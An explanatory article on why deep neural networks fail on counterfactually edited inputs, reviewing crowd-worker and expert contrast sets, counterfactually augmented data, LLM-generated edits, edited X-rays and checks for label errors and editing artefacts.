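# Why deep neural networks fail on counterfactual inputs, and why the cause is still unclear

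## What a counterfactual input is and what it means to fail on one

In machine learning, a counterfactual input is an example that someone has edited as little as possible so that its correct answer changes. For example, this invented film review is negative: "This horror film is dull, and the ending is a waste of an hour." Changing a few words makes it positive: "This horror film is gripping, and the ending is well worth an hour." The edit reverses the opinion but keeps the word "horror". Any reader can follow the change. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such a network often gets the edited version wrong, even when it gets the original right.

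For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label fit. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One edit changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the wildest, and the rating from 3 stars to 8. When the researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on the original reviews, "horror" was among its strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" among its strongest signs of a positive one. The workers had no reason to change these words, because they describe a film's genre, not the reviewer's opinion. As Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, each edited "horror" review therefore keeps the word but takes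 the opposite label. A classifier that relies on "horror" as a sign of a negative review will tend to mislabel reviews edited from negative to positive.

Researchers use edited examples for both testing and training. For testing, experts write a contrast set, which is a small group of edited versions of a single test example. A training set that combines original examples with their edited versions is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

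The film reviews belong to sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. The other task common in this research is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In one pair that Kaushik and colleagues collected, the premise describes a woman crouching on a river bank and washing dishes. The hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" is neutral, because the premise does not mention camping. Deleting "while camping" changes the label to entailment.

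Three other things share the name or look similar to counterfactual inputs. An adversarial perturbation is a change, often too small for a person to notice, that alters the model's answer but not the correct one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as the nearest input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the model. This definition doesn't involve the correct answer. If a film-review classifier relies heavily on genre, the smallest edit that flips its output may be to replace "horror" with "romance", which leaves the review as negative as before. The edited review is a valid counterfactual explanation, but it isn't a counterfactual input because the correct answer hasn't changed. The two often coincide, as in a sample edit from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*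 (2026) that turns a dull film into an engaging one and so reverses the correct answer too. The third is a contrary-to-fact premise. Answering "If the Moon had an atmosphere, would its sky be blue?" requires reasoning from a false supposition, but there need not be an original example or an edit.

### Keeping the old answer, or changing it for no reason

Write D(x) for the model's answer and o(x) for the correct one (o for "oracle", in practice usually a human reader). Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, set out two complementary errors for an input x and a changed version x*:

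- Oversensitivity: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x).
- Excessive invariance: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x).

Adversarial perturbations exploit the first error. When x* is an edited example, the second error is called undersensitivity, which means the model keeps its old answer when the edit has changed the correct one. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) calls this "insensitivity" and measures it by accuracy on only the altered pairs whose correct label has changed.

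Counting undersensitive cases requires looking at a model's answers to each pair, not just its score on the edited set. With two labels, a model that gets the original right and the edited version wrong must have kept its old answer. NLI has three labels, so a model can change its answer in response to the edit and still be wrong. A model that was wrong on the original can also keep the same answer and be right on the edited version.

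Jacobsen and colleagues showed how far excessive invariance can go, using an image classifier that also runs backwards, so that they could recompute the picture exactly from the numbers at its output end. Only some of those numbers, one score per class, decide the answer. They took the class scores from one picture and all the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second picture, yet the network gave them exactly the same probabilities, over all 1,000 classes, as the first. The network's error rate on the standard ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, against 30.4% for a common design of the time, and a similar attack worked on an ordinary network that cannot run backwards. A classifier can evidently score well on a test and still be enormously undersensitive. But researchers constructed these images to defeat a classifier, and they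 are not minimal edits, so they don't show how often an ordinary edit would expose the problem.

Defending an image model against oversensitivity can make its undersensitivity worse. The usual defence trains the model to keep its answer constant within a fixed distance of each training example. If a change within that distance alters what the picture shows, the defended model will be wrong there. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that such models were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than undefended ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images within the range where a mathematical proof guaranteed that the model's answer would stay constant. Human labellers assigned the changed images to a different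 class.

Large language models make both errors. The examples in *perturber* (2026) are multiple-choice questions with slips that a real user could make by accident. A separate judge model rated each altered question equivalent in meaning to the original, and each slip changed a right answer to a wrong one. These cases were selected, so they show that the error happens but not how often. To test for the opposite error, Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", in 50 programming problems and ran the models' code against the tests for the unchanged problem. About 46% of the programs still passed. The remaining 54% count as having reacted to the change, which is generous, because a broken program also fails the old tests.

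### What training optimises

Training a classifier means choosing weights that make its average error on n labelled examples small:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is a penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0. The procedure changes the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

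A cue is any property of the input that is statistically associated with the label, whether or not it bears on the correct answer. If 80% of the training reviews containing "horror" are negative (a made-up figure), a model can lower its average penalty by leaning towards "negative" when a review contains "horror" and the rest of the text leaves it uncertain. The same is true of "dull", and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two cases. More generally, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton point out that the standard theory of statistical learning has no concept of a spurious association. They define one causally, by asking whether intervening on the property would change which label applies.

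A spurious cue is a cue that is associated with the label in the data, even though changing the cue would not change the correct answer. This definition is disputed. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) gives "amazing" as a word that correlates with positive sentiment without causing it, though replacing the word in "an amazing film" would plainly affect the sentiment. An annotation artefact is a spurious cue that comes from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled a dataset. If workers tend to use "no" and "not" when writing contradictions, a model can often guess "contradiction" from the hypothesis without using the premise.

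A model trained to minimise average error doesn't always use the spurious cue. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues worked through a toy case with two features, which can be thought of as opinion (x₁) and genre (x₂). A hidden common cause makes the two correlate, but only opinion determines the label: y = a·x₁ + noise. Ordinary regression, which also minimises average error, then gives opinion the weight a and genre the weight zero. But if opinion is measured with noise, some weight moves to genre, because genre now carries information that the noisy measurement has lost. If every coefficient and every noise variance in their formulas equals 1, the weights on opinion and genre go from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. Text has no measurement noise, but the researchers argue that the imperfect features a network learns from a finite dataset have a similar effect. They call this analysis speculative.

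### What "distribution shift" does and doesn't explain

A common diagnosis for all such failures is distribution shift, which means that the training data and the data on which the model is used or tested have different distributions. It comes in several kinds. Let P(x) be the probability that the text x occurs, and P(y|x) the probability that the label is y given the whole text.

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays. Different texts turn up, but each would get the same label as before.
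- Label shift: the proportions of the labels, P(y), change, while the texts within each label look as they did.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) itself changes, so that the same text now deserves another label, as when a term of abuse becomes slang for praise.

Out-of-domain data, meaning test data for the same task from another source, usually involve covariate shift. For example, the word "horror" rarely appears in reviews of kitchen appliances, so a model that learned to rely on it from film reviews can seldom use it there.

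Edited examples are nastier. "Horror" occurs as often as before and now points the wrong way. To see how that can happen without any change in what counts as a positive review, write c for the cue and consider P(y|c), the probability of the label given only that the text contains the cue:

P(y|c) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x|c), summing over all texts x that contain c

The editor changes P(x|c), the mix of texts in which the word "horror" appears, but not P(y|x), since a review that calls a horror film gripping is positive in either dataset. In the made-up example above, 80 of every 100 original "horror" reviews are negative. After the editor flips the opinion in all of them, only 20 are, so the word now predicts a positive label instead of a negative one. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise treats spurious correlations as a special case of something more general, in which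 the relation between a feature and the label changes from one domain to another.

The edited data are shifted, but the shift alone doesn't determine whether a model fails. The rule "horror means negative" gets 80 of those 100 originals right but only 20 of the 100 edited versions, while the rule "go by the opinion expressed" does equally well on both. Real models differ in the same way. On the edited IMDb reviews, the word-counting classifier of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton dropped to the level of guessing, while BERT, a network that had already trained on a large body of general text, lost about five points. "Distribution shift" describes the condition under which the failure appears, but it doesn't explain why the model learned a rule that breaks under that condition when a sturdier rule was also available.

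### The black box and the candidate causes

We can't tell which rule a neural network follows just by reading its numbers. People call these networks black boxes, which is slightly misleading, since anyone who has the file can read every weight and record every intermediate number as the network processes a review. But no single weight means "horror counts as negative". The word's influence is spread across a great many weights, each of which also helps process other words.

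Measurements inside an image model can show that it behaves differently under shift without revealing the rule it follows. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied weights by the signals passing through them, noted which products were large for each class of image, and computed how far the classes differed. For one trained network, the average difference was 0.365 on ordinary photographs and 0.064 on stylised pictures of the same kinds of object. The classes were therefore less distinct inside the network under shift, but this result does not identify a feature that the network relied on.

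The cause has to come from experiments, then, and there are five main candidates, which can also act together.

A model may appear to fail because the test is faulty. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a set of restaurant reviews that crowd workers edited to change the sentiment about food or service. In 89 cases, a majority of five other workers judged that the label the edit was meant to change had stayed the same. A model is right to keep its answer on those reviews.

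The training data may contain spurious cues that the model has picked up, as with "horror".

Training may be more likely to produce some rules than others that fit the data equally well. Simplicity bias and underspecification are the terms for two versions of this idea.

A network may contain the relevant information but not use it. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, and it reached 100% accuracy. Yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first one ignored, did not have this weakness.

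The model may instead recognise a familiar text and give the familiar answer. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the descriptive function name in their altered programming problems with a neutral one, the typical share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%, as one would expect if the descriptive name had been prompting the models to reproduce a well-known solution.

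## Making edited examples and measuring the drop in accuracy

Researchers have to show that accuracy drops on edited examples before they can choose between these causes, and the size of the drop depends a good deal on who writes the edits and how. This section starts with the 2019 study by Kaushik and colleagues because later researchers have reused both its procedure and its data.

### How crowd workers edited reviews and sentence pairs

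The film reviews came from a public IMDb collection. Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest fifth of its training reviews to keep the editing manageable. They then sampled 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, from the remaining 20,000. They recruited editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each review to two of them.

The researchers then read the edited reviews over four weeks and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. For 60 of the original reviews, neither worker had produced an acceptable edit. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked one edited version at random. They split the resulting pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned 65 cents for it.

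Picking at random matters because two workers rarely edited a review in the same places. The researchers marked the positions each worker had changed, then divided the number both had changed by the number at least one had changed. This overlap averaged 25.5%, but it was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest. There are many ways to turn praise into complaint, so low agreement doesn't mean the edits are bad. But any score on the edited reviews comes from one sample of the possible edits, and other editors might have written harder or easier ones.

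Some workers made obvious edits, such as replacing "captivating" with "mind numbing" or inserting an adjective like "predictable". Others were more subtle. One turned a fact into a hope by changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. A third inserted "(or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" into a reviewer's admission that a film has hardly any action. Edits like these keep nearly all the original words, including most of the approving ones.

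Natural language inference (NLI) needs a more elaborate procedure because there are two sentences to edit and three possible labels. Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI, a large public NLI dataset. Workers revised each pair to fit each of the two labels it did not have, once by editing only the premise and once by editing only the hypothesis, so every original has four edited versions. In one pair, the premise is "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" and the hypothesis is "He is fishing", which is neutral. A worker added "with only a camera" to the premise, and the label became contradiction. In another pair, changing "an elderly woman" to "an elderly person" in the premise changed the label from entailment to neutral.

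Three other workers then judged whether each new label was right. If all three agreed, their judgment was final; otherwise, the researchers decided. An original stayed in the dataset only if it had valid edits of both sentences for both new labels, a rule that removed about 9% of the data. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. For example, one worker changed "A woman is cutting something with scissors" to "A woman is reading something about scissors" and labelled it a contradiction of "A woman uses a tool", but a careful reader could call it neutral.

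### The first measurements

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of sentiment classifier on original reviews only, first on the 1,707 and later on about 19,000. They tested each classifier on the 488 original test reviews and their 488 edited versions. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | 1,707 training reviews: original → edited | 19,000 training reviews: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
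| Support vector machine | 80.0% → 51.0% | 87.8% → 60.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% → 47.3% | 84.3% → 42.8% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% → 55.7% | 86.3% → 68.0% |
| ELMo with LSTM | 81.9% → 66.7% | 86.5% → 64.3% |
| BERT | 87.4% → 82.2% | 93.2% → 88.3% |

The support vector machine is the word-counting classifier that learned to treat "horror" as a bad sign, and naive Bayes also uses word counts. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads the text word by word in both directions and starts with no knowledge of the language. ELMo and BERT were pretrained on a large body of general text. All five models date from 2019 or earlier, so the table records the first measurements of the effect and provides little evidence about current systems.

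BERT loses far less accuracy than the other models. Its drop with the smaller training set, 5.2 points, is about 25 of the 488 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have exposed BERT to text in which the spurious associations did not hold. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the table, because BERT is also much larger than the Bi-LSTM and has a different design. The ELMo model was also pretrained, and it lost less than the Bi-LSTM with 1,707 training reviews (15.2 points against 23.6) but more with 19,000 (22.2 against 18.3).

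Training on more original reviews raised accuracy on the standard test but did much less to narrow the gap between original and edited reviews. With about eleven times as many reviews, the support vector machine's loss went from 29.0 points to 26.9 and BERT's from 5.2 to 4.9. Naive Bayes got worse on the edited reviews and ended below chance. The Bi-LSTM benefited most from the extra data, but its accuracy still dropped 18 points on the edited reviews. These results are roughly what one would expect from the account of training in terms of cues. Another 17,000 reviews from the same website contain more of the same associations between genre and opinion, so adding them does little to reduce a model's reliance on those associations.

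In natural language inference (NLI), BERT's advantage disappears. The researchers trained it on three different amounts of original SNLI pairs. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

| Original training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised hypothesis | Revised premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 | 72.2% | 59.5% | 39.7% |
| 8,300 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 44.6% |
| 500,000 | 90.4% | 74.3% | 54.3% |

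With 300 times as much training data, or half a million examples, BERT gained about 15 points on the revised premises, but it still did worse on them than the model with the least data did on the originals. The gap in accuracy between original pairs and revised premises grew from 32.5 points to 36.1, so neither pretraining nor the extra data removed the failure.

The growing gap doesn't mean that BERT was paying less attention to the premise, though. Suppose a model ignored the premise altogether. It would give the same answer to an original pair and to both of its revised-premise versions. Those two versions carry the two labels that the original lacks, so whenever the model was right on the original it would be wrong on both, and whenever it was wrong on the original it would be right on exactly one. If its accuracy on the originals is a, its accuracy on the revised premises is

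(1 − a) / 2

A model that ignores the premise would score 13.9% at a = 0.722 and 4.8% at a = 0.904. BERT scored 39.7% and 54.3%, so it used the premise to some extent in both cases. With more data, its score was further above that of a model that ignores the premise. The drop in percentage points can hide this, because a more accurate model can lose more points.

The same reasoning suggests why revising the premise lowers accuracy more than revising the hypothesis. When only the premise changes, any cue in the hypothesis remains and still points to the old label, whereas an edit to the hypothesis may accidentally remove the cue. But models trained only on edited examples also lose accuracy on the originals, so part of the drop may come from differences between the two sets of text rather than from a failure to learn the task.

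### Contrast sets written by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argue that the people who built a dataset should write the edits for it, because they know which abilities it is meant to test and these are hard to explain to crowd workers. In their procedure, these experts list the phenomena that matter for the task, then sample examples from the test set and edit them according to the list. They don't look at any model's answers while editing, because that would steer them towards that model's quirks.

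Formally, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of inputs x′ that lie within some distance ε of an original x, usually with a different correct label. No one has a satisfactory measure of distance between texts, so Gardner and colleagues leave it to experts to judge which edits are close enough to the original and which to include in the sample.

They also introduced a stricter score, contrast consistency, which is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. In a two-label task where each original has one edit that changes the correct label, a model that gives the same answer to both scores 50% on ordinary accuracy, which may look like random guessing, and zero on consistency.

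Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the state of the art at the time. Five of the results follow, as percentages. All measure accuracy except the DROP figures, which measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Dataset and task | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is the film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
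| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing: which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency scores cannot be compared across rows, because a model has to get every example in a set right, and some sets contain one edit while others contain several.

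For IMDb, the experts edited the same 488 test reviews as the crowd workers and used the same BERT setup. BERT's accuracy fell by 9.6 points on the experts' edits. On the crowd workers' edits, the BERT model with the closest starting accuracy (93.2%) had lost 4.9 points. Because the original reviews were the same, BERT seemed robust in the first measurements partly because of who made the edits.

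BERT was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits, which adds up to 22.0%. The consistency score implies that 22.2% of pairs contained at least one error, so the two kinds of error almost never occurred in the same pair. Because there are only two labels and each expert edit reversed the correct one, BERT gave both versions the same label in more than a fifth of the pairs, despite its 94% accuracy on the standard test.

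The parsing result is the most extreme. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Each sentence has only two sensible choices, so random guessing would get both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time. The parser got both right 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it has a fixed preference for one attachment for a given combination of words, and applies it whatever the rest of the phrase contains. The same parser design scores 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark, where sentences like these are too rare to affect the average.

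Researchers who had not written the edits also took four of the tests. On IMDb they scored 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edits, so the edited reviews were no harder for people. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, which suggests that some of the model's 15-point loss there came from the edited questions being harder.

Expert editing takes time. Most edits took one to three minutes, but those for parsing took ten to fifteen. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits for 588 film reviews. The score also depends on which phenomena the experts choose to test. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events, so a different mixture would have produced a different average. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can show that a model has the task wrong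 somewhere near the original example, but even a high score doesn't show that it has the task right, because no one can write and label every possible neighbour.

### Edits generated by language models

Automatic editing is attractive because editing by hand can take 70 hours of expert time. Gardner and colleagues were sceptical of it. They argued that a program can't reliably edit an example so that its correct label changes unless it can already do the task.

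Early word-swapping methods did not always change a review's sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives some examples. One reviewer of a poor adaptation found it amazing that its makers had the guts to call it *Wuthering Heights*. A program replaced "amazing" with "unimpressive", and the review remained negative. Another reviewer regretted having to rent a console but couldn't wait to buy the game. The program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", and the review remained positive.

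Howard and colleagues responded by loosening the requirement that edits be minimal. They trained a language model on text with only the desired sentiment and forced it to reuse the nouns of the original review. This produces more natural sentences, and they consider the loss of similarity acceptable in training data. It is a bigger problem in a test, because when most of the review is new, comparing it with the original can't show which change caused a wrong answer.

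Large language models let researchers simply ask for an edit. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the models promising for most tasks but weak on complicated ones such as relation extraction, which involves identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. They say the models are limited partly by their own performance on the task, which is the same objection Gardner raised.

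How good the edits are depends on who checks them. *iFlip* (2026) uses three common automatic measures: validity, minimality (similarity to the original) and fluency. It defines validity as

(1/N) · Σ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x̃ᵢ)]

where x̃ᵢ is the edited version of xᵢ, M is the classifier under study, and the bracket counts 1 if the classifier's answer changes. This is a sensible measure for counterfactual explanations, whose purpose is to flip the classifier. Using it to filter a test set would be a disaster. Suppose that 100 edits all reverse the correct label and that a two-label classifier, right on all 100 originals, misses 20 of the reversals. The formula gives the edits a validity of 80%. A researcher who threw out the 20 "invalid" ones would then find that the classifier is perfect.

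A separate model can act as judge instead, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Truth or Twist?* how much such judges differ from human readers. They had five open language models edit examples from three datasets with two prompting methods, then asked 90 native English speakers to label 45 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset.

- On SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, people confirmed that the label had changed in 42% to 73% of cases.
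- On AG News, where the task is to assign a news story to one of four topics, the range was 62% to 87%.
- On SNLI it was 100% throughout.

The low figures for sentiment are surprising because sentiment looks like the easiest of the three tasks. The largest editor, with 70 billion weights, produced the lowest figure. If a researcher assumed that all of its edits had worked, a classifier that always agreed with the human readers would score 42% and would appear to have failed badly.

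Even the best of Wang's judge models differed from the human readers by 23 percentage points on average. On SNLI every judge counted fewer changed labels than people did, and on SST-2 most counted more. Judges trained on the dataset in question were among the worst, although they were the most accurate classifiers. The human labels are also uncertain, because agreement between annotators was only moderate, but Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the process still needs people.

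An alternative is to generate many edits and use automatic checks to discard most of the bad ones. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) does this for a task in which each part of a product has its own label. For example, an edit to "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull" should reverse the opinion of the screen without changing the opinion of the battery. The system finds the words that express the opinion, rewrites only those, repairs the grammar and then tests the result for unwanted changes and contradictions. It kept 69% of its candidates. Of these, 92.4% reversed the intended opinion, 91.1% left the others unchanged and 4.6% contradicted themselves. When words were simply replaced from a list of opposites, 46.7% of the edits that passed the checks contradicted themselves, for example by calling a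 trackpad "poor and smooth".

On these edits, DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, changed its answer about the edited part in 72.1% of cases, compared with 87.2% accuracy on the ordinary test. BERT changed its answer in 61.3% of cases, compared with 82.6% accuracy on the ordinary test. The shortfall is similar to the earlier ones, but a classifier, not a person, decided whether each edit had reversed the opinion. By the system's own figures, about 8% of the edits had not reversed it, which can explain some of DeBERTa's failures.

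Automatic edits can also make a test too easy. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) asked several language models to make test examples more challenging with minimal changes, then ran DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the results. Compared with the originals, GPT-4o's edits raised DistilBERT's accuracy from 93.4% to 95.4% on IMDb and from 94.6% to 95.2% on AG News, but lowered it from 86.3% to 80.6% on SNLI.

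GPT-4o was instructed to keep the correct label the same, so its edits are not counterfactual inputs. They test for oversensitivity, and they don't show that GPT-4o would write easy edits if asked to reverse the label. They do show that asking for difficult edits doesn't guarantee getting them. On IMDb, GPT-4o changed about as much of each review as Gardner's experts had, with an average edit distance of 0.133 against 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. DistilBERT's accuracy fell by more than 11 points on the experts' label-changing edits but rose by two points on GPT-4o's label-preserving edits.

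A large drop on such a set can also be misleading. DistilBERT's accuracy fell to 48.6% on the SNLI examples edited by Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Llama 2 rewrote nearly half of each example, and no human checked whether the old label still applied. Some of the drop may well come from examples where the edit changed the correct label, so that DistilBERT's right answers were counted as wrong.

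In a separate experiment on explanations, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did ask GPT-4o to change the label. Its edits flipped DistilBERT's answer on 99.6% of IMDb reviews, at an average edit distance of 0.56. Asking it to identify the important words first lowered the distance to 0.39 and the success rate to 93.6%. Unrestricted edits can nearly always flip a classifier's answer, but they are no longer small.

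### Editing images

The method also works on pictures. NLVR2, one of the datasets in the work of Gardner and colleagues, pairs a sentence with two photographs. The experts sometimes changed the correct answer by keeping the sentence and replacing a photograph. For example, they used a picture with a different number of dogs to make a true sentence false. The new photograph also has different dogs and a different background, so such edits are hardly minimal.

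Generative models allow finer control. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) edited chest X-rays to look as if they came from another make of scanner. They trained a generative model on X-rays labelled with the scanner type and the patient's sex, but not the diagnosis. To edit an X-ray, the model computes a set of hidden numbers that describe it, then regenerates the image from the same numbers with the scanner type changed. Reusing the numbers is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

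The edits to the X-rays don't change the diagnosis, so they test for oversensitivity rather than undersensitivity. As with label-changing edits, researchers change one thing, hold the rest fixed and measure what happens to accuracy.

Stammel and colleagues also checked their edited test against a real change of conditions, which is hard to do with film reviews. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on images from one manufacturer's scanners, then tested them on edited images and on real ones from another manufacturer, matched for age group and diagnosis. Across 18 trained classifiers, the change in performance on edited images correlated at 0.93 with the change on real ones. For the best of the usual stress tests, which alter brightness, contrast or sharpness, the correlation was 0.30. When the switch between manufacturers was made in one direction, the classifiers did better on the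 real images from the new manufacturer. Results on the edited images predicted that improvement, but the usual tests did not.

The agreement was weaker for mammograms, at 0.69, and the edited images showed a smaller drop in performance than actually occurred, especially for one older scanner. The 18 results are not independent, since they share designs and test images, and no radiologist assessed the edited images. The generative model must also be trained on images from the new scanner, though it doesn't need their diagnoses, so a hospital can't use it to test for a scanner that no one has yet used on a patient.

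## Checking whether the test itself produces the failure

A model can lose accuracy on edited examples because of what it has learned or because of something in the edited set. Some of the new labels may be wrong, the wording may be odd, or the examples may be harder for people too. The training data may also have included few examples like them. A sound study therefore needs independent relabelling of the edited examples, human scores on both the original and edited versions, and a control set whose edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Gardner and colleagues reports all of these checks, but their figures allow rough estimates of how much of the drop in accuracy the test could cause.

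### Wrong labels

Suppose a two-label classifier finds the edited examples no harder than the originals, and would get the same share a of them right if all the labels were correct. But a share e of the edited labels are wrong. The classifier loses credit when it is right and the label is wrong, and gains credit when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, its measured accuracy falls by

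e · (2a − 1)

Neither team calculated how many wrong labels it would take to explain the results, but the reported accuracies are enough for an estimate. The word-counting support vector machine's accuracy fell from 80.0% on original reviews to 51.0% on the crowd workers' edits. Wrong labels could explain that drop only if about 48% of the edited reviews were mislabeled, which anyone reading them would have noticed. BERT's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.2%, which wrong labels on 7% of the edited reviews would be enough to explain.

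Kaushik and colleagues checked the edited reviews themselves but don't report that anyone else relabelled them. A BERT model they trained on both original and edited reviews gives some indirect reassurance, because its predictions matched 95.1% of the labels on the edited test reviews. Unless the model had also learned the labelling errors, no more than about 5% of those labels can be wrong. Errors at that rate could still account for most of BERT's drop in accuracy.

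Edits by language models are much riskier. Even in the best set of film-review sentences from Wang and colleagues, people confirmed 73% of the intended label changes. A classifier that labeled 90% of those sentences correctly would score about 68% against the intended labels.

The person who relabels an example should not know which answer the editor intended. The workers who checked Kaushik's NLI pairs saw the proposed label and judged whether it was accurate, which makes it easy to approve a doubtful pair. Wang's participants instead chose from the full list of labels. Wang and colleagues also found that, if a model has to do the judging, the safest choice is one from a different model family that was not trained on the dataset. Such judges were the closest match to people about twice as often as they were the worst.

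### Patterns left by the editing

Kaushik and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training classifiers only on the 1,707 revised reviews and testing them on originals. The support vector machine scored 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. So the revised reviews contain patterns that don't hold in ordinary reviews.

Some of these patterns come from the editors' vocabulary. To make a negative review positive, editors most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and inserted words such as "great", "best" and "amazing". This probably explains why the support vector machine scored 11 points higher when trained and tested on revised reviews than when trained and tested on originals. Other patterns reverse associations found in the original reviews, so a classifier trained on the revised versions can learn to treat "horror" as a sign of a positive review.

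The two directions together give a way to separate a test that is harder for every classifier from a mismatch between training and test data. Call the extra difficulty of the edited set d, and the cost of training on one kind of text and testing on the other m. A classifier trained on originals loses L₁ = d + m when it moves to the edited set. A classifier trained on edited examples loses L₂ = m − d when it moves to the originals, because it escapes the extra difficulty. It follows that

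d = (L₁ − L₂) / 2 and m = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

Kaushik and colleagues did not perform this analysis. It assumes that a mismatch reduces performance equally in both directions, which may not be true. The losses in the table come from their figures for models trained on about 1,700 originals or on the edited versions of those originals. All values are percentage points.

| Classifier and edited set | L₁: trained on originals | L₂: trained on edits | Extra difficulty d | Mismatch m |
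|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, reviews | 29.0 | 32.9 | −2.0 | 31.0 |
| Naive Bayes, reviews | 27.6 | 37.8 | −5.1 | 32.7 |
| Bi-LSTM, reviews | 23.6 | 26.6 | −1.5 | 25.1 |
| ELMo with LSTM, reviews | 15.2 | 18.2 | −1.5 | 16.7 |
| BERT, reviews | 5.2 | 10.4 | −2.6 | 7.8 |
| BERT, NLI with revised premise | 32.5 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 24.1 |
| BERT, NLI with revised hypothesis | 12.7 | −4.9 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

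On this estimate, the revised reviews are slightly easier than the originals, so difficulty explains none of the drop. The revised NLI pairs are eight or nine points harder, whether workers edited the premise or the hypothesis. That accounts for most of the drop on revised hypotheses but only about a quarter of the drop on revised premises.

In the last row, BERT trained on revised hypotheses unexpectedly did better on the originals (71.9%) than on revised hypotheses (67.0%), so there was no reverse failure. Crowd workers made both sets of NLI edits, so editing alone can't explain why only one set produces a large mismatch. The likely reason is that revising the premise leaves the cues in the old hypothesis in place, while a revised hypothesis can introduce cues of the usual kind.

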